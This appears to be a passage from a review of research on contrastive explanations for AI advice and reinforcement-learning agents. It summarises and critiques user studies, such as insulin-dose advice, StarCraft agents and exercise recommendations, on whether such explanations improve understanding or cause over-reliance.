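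Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the concepts are hand-crafted. They also object more generally that contrastive methods for agents mostly compare the resulting states and neglect goals, objectives and unexpected events. In one of their examples, an agent moves right because it picked up a blue key earlier and is heading for the blue lock. Simulating the future might show the agent opening the lock, but not that it is going there because it has the key.

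Saulières counts 238 papers directly on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method. Van der Waa and colleagues did not test their method against Hayes and Shah's.

### Later ways to contrast actions and policies

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as an example of contrastive explanation, but object that it has no underlying causal model. Their own causal model is a graph that shows how each action affects certain variables, and how these affect others, up to the ones that bring rewards. Designers draw the graph by hand, and the program estimates how strong each effect is while the agent learns.

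In one of their examples, from the strategy game StarCraft II, a user asks why the agent built supply depots and not barracks. The program traces the effects of both actions through the graph and keeps only the differences. The agent has one supply depot, but according to the model it would have three in the situation where barracks would be the right choice. The program therefore answers that the agent needs more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

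In a study with 120 participants, these explanations satisfied people more than the alternatives did and better helped them predict the agent's actions, but did not significantly affect trust. Unlike a list of outcomes, a causal chain shows how an action leads to a reward, but designers have to supply a whole graph rather than just a list of concepts. Saulières mentions later methods that learn the graph from data. *CausalXRL* (2026) also uses causal graphs and cites Madumal and colleagues.

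Lin and colleagues (2021) address the gap between an explanation and the agent's actual reasons. In their method, embedded self-predictions, the agent calculates the value of each action from predictions about features that people can understand. An explanation that compares these predictions for two actions therefore uses the same numbers that the agent used to choose between them. However, designers have to build the agent this way from the start, whereas van der Waa and colleagues' method can be added to an existing agent.

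Saulières reports that Alabdulkarim and Riedl (2022) do force the agent to take the alternative actions that the user proposes, and then let it continue with its own policy. They also estimate how much each type of reward contributes to the two sequences.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) make the agent take its second-best action and show the outcome together with that of its preferred action. In their simulated highway, a red rectangle splits off from the agent's car and shows where the other action would have taken it over the next seven steps. Viewers have to work out why the agent made its choice. In two studies, people were better at ranking what an agent valued when they saw both this comparison and the agent's expected reward broken down by type than when they saw either alone. Amitai and colleagues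 suggest that future work let users choose the alternative action.

Some newer methods look for the foil by optimisation. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, look for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its average return to a chosen target. They minimise

|J_π − R_target| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where J_π is the return of the new policy π, D_KL measures how far π departs from the original policy π₀, and k sets how much that departure counts. They call this the first framework to analyse policies with counterfactual explanations of this kind, and their review of earlier work doesn't mention the 2018 paper.

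Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest change to a series of actions that would have earned a higher reward. Their method handles actions that can take any value in a range, such as insulin doses. In their example, an hour of a diabetes patient's treatment scores 12.8, and slightly different doses would have scored 13.7. Dong and colleagues credit the idea to a 2021 paper by Tsirtsis and colleagues, not to van der Waa and colleagues.

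Dong and colleagues' method uses an alternative that earns more reward to show how the agent could have done better. In the 2018 method, the alternative comes from the user's question, such as "why not go right?" It may be worse than what the agent did, in which case the comparison shows what the agent avoided.

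## Do contrastive explanations help the people who receive them?

In 2018 van der Waa and Neerincx asked 82 people which explanations they preferred, but did not test whether the explanations helped. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, including Neerincx, tested this in *Evaluating XAI* (2021). They gave people advice on insulin doses and compared two styles of contrastive explanation with no explanation. One style helped people name the factor behind a piece of advice. Neither led to significantly better decisions, and both made people follow the advice more often, apparently even when it was wrong.

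### The insulin task

Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose before a meal. Each trial described a situation by three factors, such as planned exercise, hours of sleep and temperature. A fictitious system then advised a higher or lower dose than usual. Six factors affected the dose, and three others, such as mood, did not. More than 17 minutes of planned exercise called for a lower dose, and less than six hours of sleep called for a higher one.

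One group saw rule-based explanations, another saw example-based ones, and a control group saw only the advice. The paper illustrates the two styles with a cold day on which the system advises a lower dose. The rule-based explanation is that the temperature is below 10 degrees, and that above 30 degrees the system would have advised a normal dose. The example-based explanation describes an earlier day at 7 degrees, when a lower dose proved correct, and another at 31 degrees, when a normal dose did.

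The researchers wrote these explanations by hand, so the experiments tested a style of explanation and not the foil tree algorithm. The paper cites foil trees as one way to generate such rules. Hand-written rules can state a system's thresholds exactly, whereas a foil tree only approximates them, so foil tree explanations might have done worse.

The design also can't show what the contrast itself contributed, because both styles were contrastive and no group received an explanation without a foil. With only two possible doses, there was only one possible foil. Van der Waa and colleagues simplified the task this way because they considered the choice of foil outside the study's scope.

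They expected rules to improve people's understanding of the system, and therefore their decisions. They expected examples of past successes to be more persuasive, which would make decisions worse whenever the system was wrong.

### Understanding the system

In the first experiment, 45 people went through 18 practice situations with the system's advice. Two of the groups also received an explanation. All participants then saw 30 new situations without advice. For each one, they predicted what the system would advise and picked the factor they thought was decisive.

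People who had seen rules picked the right factor significantly more often than the other groups (p < 0.001). This is closer to recall than to understanding, because the rules had named the decisive factor throughout the practice trials. Even people without explanations got nearly 70% right, compared with 33% for guessing. The examples gave no significant benefit.

Neither style significantly helped people predict the advice in new situations (p = 0.264). The statistics for this result contain a misprint. The paper gives F(2, 42) = 14.816 and an effect size of 0.414, the same figures it gives for naming the factor. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and an F of 14.816 would mean a p-value of about 0.00001, whereas a p-value of 0.264 requires an F of about 1.4. The p-value is probably correct, since van der Waa and colleagues treat the result as non-significant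 throughout.

People who had seen rules also felt more strongly that they understood the system than the control group did (p = 0.001). But this feeling had almost no correlation with how well people predicted the advice (−0.007), and no significant correlation with how often they named the right factor. According to the discussion, rules also gave people a stronger feeling of understanding than examples did, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.072).

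### Following the advice

In the second experiment, 45 other people used a system that was right two thirds of the time. Some of its thresholds were slightly off. For example, it treated heat as a reason for a higher dose only above 31 degrees, when the correct threshold was 26. During the 18 practice trials, people learned after each choice whether it was correct, so they could find out where the system went wrong. In the 30 test trials, everyone saw the advice before choosing a dose, and two of the groups also saw an explanation.

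Both groups that received explanations followed the advice more often than the control group (p < 0.001 for examples, p = 0.049 for rules). Examples were not significantly more persuasive than rules (p = 0.068). The number of correct decisions did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = 0.192).

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. Their measure of persuasive power counts all the advice that people followed, and they don't report a separate result for wrong advice, but arithmetic supports their conclusion. People chose between two doses, so each extra piece of correct advice they followed added a correct decision and each extra piece of wrong advice removed one. If an explanation makes someone follow six more pieces of advice without changing the number of correct decisions, three of those six must have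 been wrong. The average number of correct decisions rose slightly with explanations, so the share of wrong advice among the extra advice followed may have been somewhat below half.

The result for rules is fragile. The researchers excluded one person in that group who followed the advice only a third of the time. They say the exclusion affected the outcome but don't say how. The p-value was 0.049 without this person, so the effect of rules would very probably not have been significant if the person had been included.

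The groups were also small, with about 15 people each. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large. The study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in decisions.

Larger studies have also found over-reliance, where people follow wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) used 274 participants to compare advice alone with advice explained by features, by examples or by both. No style improved people's reliance on the AI, and the styles with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance but hardly changed accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from trials where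 the AI was wrong. Neither study was designed to test contrast, so over-reliance seems to be a problem with explanations more generally.

In the 2021 study, van der Waa and colleagues deliberately measured how often people followed advice instead of how much they trusted it. They also didn't measure how carefully anyone read the explanations, and people may have read them closely and found them convincing. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond what the study measured when it cites the finding for the claim that people trust predictions more readily when they come with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully.

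### Why the explanations did so little

Van der Waa and colleagues think their explanations failed because they didn't convey why the system behaved as it did. A rule gives the temperature at which the advice changes but doesn't explain why heat should affect an insulin dose. After the experiments, most participants who had received explanations mentioned having trouble applying them to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held. This is consistent with the StarCraft study by Madumal and colleagues, in which explanations built from causal chains helped people predict what an agent would do.

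No group in the insulin experiments received a causal explanation, however, so the diagnosis is untested there. The diagnosis is also less convincing for the second experiment than for the first. Someone who knew why heat matters still would not know whether the right threshold is 26 or 31 degrees, and the system's mistakes came from differences of that kind. For the first experiment, van der Waa and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that the system's advice was too intuitive for explanations to add much.

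They acknowledge several other limitations. The participants were healthy people imagining an illness, and they may have had too little practice to work out thresholds from examples. Because different people took part in the two experiments, the results can't show whether those who understood the system better were also better at resisting its wrong advice.

The paper also cites a review of 62 articles on explainable agents and robots, in which 97% of the articles stressed that explanations serve a user need, yet 41% did not test theirs with users. It recommends that researchers who run such tests first define what an explanation is meant to achieve and draw a diagram of the effects they expect, so that even a negative result is useful as evidence against a stated theory. They should choose a task and participants that suit the study's purpose, and use a controlled setting if they can.

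Van der Waa and colleagues recommend measuring both what people report and what they do. They also advise against making participants focus on the explanations, and suggest checking whether one style is better presented than another. Their own results support combining measures, because a questionnaire alone would have suggested that rules gave people a better understanding of the system, although the rules did not significantly improve their predictions.

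### Contrastive and complete explanations compared

An experiment has to include explanations without a contrast to show what a contrast adds. In *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) studied explanations of why a system did something and of why it did not do something else. The second kind answers a question close to the contrastive one. According to van der Waa and colleagues' summary of the results, rules helped people understand the system, especially when they answered "why" rather than "why not".

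*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared contrastive explanations of an agent's policy with complete ones. Participants saw an agent in a maze of 20 by 20 squares and used a decision tree to predict its next move. In a complete explanation, every leaf of the tree gave a move. In a contrastive one, some leaves only indicated that the agent would do the same as Alice, another player whose simple policy the participants had memorised. Alice goes up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stays put if something blocks her way.

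The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions, so the results come from people fairly comfortable with such puzzles. Each participant answered eight questions, one for each type of explanation in each of four combinations of tree size. A small tree had 4 or 5 leaves and a large one 9 or 10. The table shows which type did significantly better and how often people predicted the move correctly.

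| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster answers | Rated easier | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No difference | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No difference | No difference | 84% | 92% |

Complete explanations were never significantly worse than contrastive ones, and they were better on at least one measure whenever they were no larger. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping Alice's policy in mind took extra effort. None of the differences in accuracy was significant.

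The last row matters most, because contrast is supposed to make explanations shorter. In that row, the two types took about the same time, and accuracy was slightly, but not significantly, higher with the contrastive type. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to do comparatively better when a complete explanation would be much larger than any they tested, as it would be for many real agents.

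This experiment doesn't directly test the 2018 reinforcement learning method. Narayanan and colleagues contrasted whole policies by listing where the agent's moves differ from Alice's, whereas the 2018 method contrasts the consequences of two policies from the current state. Their participants learned that the agent goes right where Alice goes up, but not what either move leads to. There was also nothing to learn about the agent's reasons, because the researchers generated its policies at random. The foil was a policy the researchers had taught the participants, not an alternative that a surprised user had asked about.

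### Learning from a predicted foil

Contrastive explanations did help people in a much larger experiment, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024). Buçinca and colleagues object to taking foils from the AI model itself, because the model's closest alternative may not be the one a person has in mind. The same objection applies to the foil tree's default foil. Buçinca and colleagues instead trained a second model on laypeople's answers to predict which wrong answer people were likely to give.

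Their participants recommended one of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation lists everything that favours pilates, including its intensity and the fact that Natalie likes indoor group activities.

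The 628 people in the analysis solved five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, and then five more alone. After adjustment for scores on the first five tasks, people who had seen contrastive explanations with a predicted foil got 47% of the last five right, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for people who had received no help from the AI. The improvement over ordinary explanations was significant (p = 0.02) but modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. Buçinca and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the learning lasts.

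Two other groups received contrastive explanations with different foils. One group got randomly chosen foils and scored 41%, which was lower than with predicted foils, but not significantly (p = 0.09). People in the other group chose an exercise first, and the explanation used their choice as the foil. They scored 43%, which was not significantly better than with ordinary explanations, although their own choice should have been the ideal foil. One possible reason is that those who had already agreed with the AI got an ordinary explanation. People in this group also felt less competent and less free in their choices than those who saw a predicted foil. These results suggest a possible problem for methods that wait for the user to name the foil, as the 2018 method for agents does.

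While the AI was helping, contrastive explanations made no significant difference to people's decisions. They decided correctly 56% of the time with a predicted foil and 58% with ordinary explanations. On tasks where the AI was wrong, both groups followed it 58% of the time. Across all the groups with AI help, people got 14% of these tasks right, compared with 29% for people working alone.

The design gave contrastive explanations little chance to prevent these errors, because whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was also wrong and usually less tempting than the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing cases in which the foil is better than the AI's answer, which would show whether a contrast can help people notice a mistake.

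### Explaining the consequences of both options

Neerincx returned to explanation by consequences in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025). In this study, 72 people supervised a simulated robot searching burning offices for victims. The robot estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, for instance whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured person. It made the less sensitive decisions itself and left the others to the participant, who could overrule this division at any time. Each participant worked with two versions of the robot, one that handed over about 71% of decisions and one that handed over about 19%.

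All participants saw the options and the estimated sensitivity. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw how much each feature of the situation had contributed to the estimate, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options. As in the insulin study, the researchers wrote the consequences by hand. People who saw consequences overruled the robot's division of decisions significantly more often than either of the other groups, and in particular took back more decisions for themselves. The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust or on a combined score for meaningful human control.

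Verhagen and colleagues take this as a sign that consequences make people more aware of their moral responsibility. That is plausible, and some participants gave responsibility as their reason for taking over. But the study doesn't show that taking over led to better decisions. Most participants rescued every victim, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to the number rescued. Most participants were between 25 and 34 and came from the university or the researchers' personal contacts.

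The effect is the opposite of the one in the insulin study, where explanations made people go along with the system. This may be because the firefighting explanations gave the advantages and drawbacks of both options, while the insulin explanations only supported the system's advice. Buçinca and colleagues mention a similar finding from fact-checking research, that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they saw evidence both for and against a claim. Still, the firefighting study did not test a contrastive explanation in the sense of the 2018 papers. Verhagen and colleagues leave that to future work, and suggest explaining what would have led the robot to divide the decisions differently.
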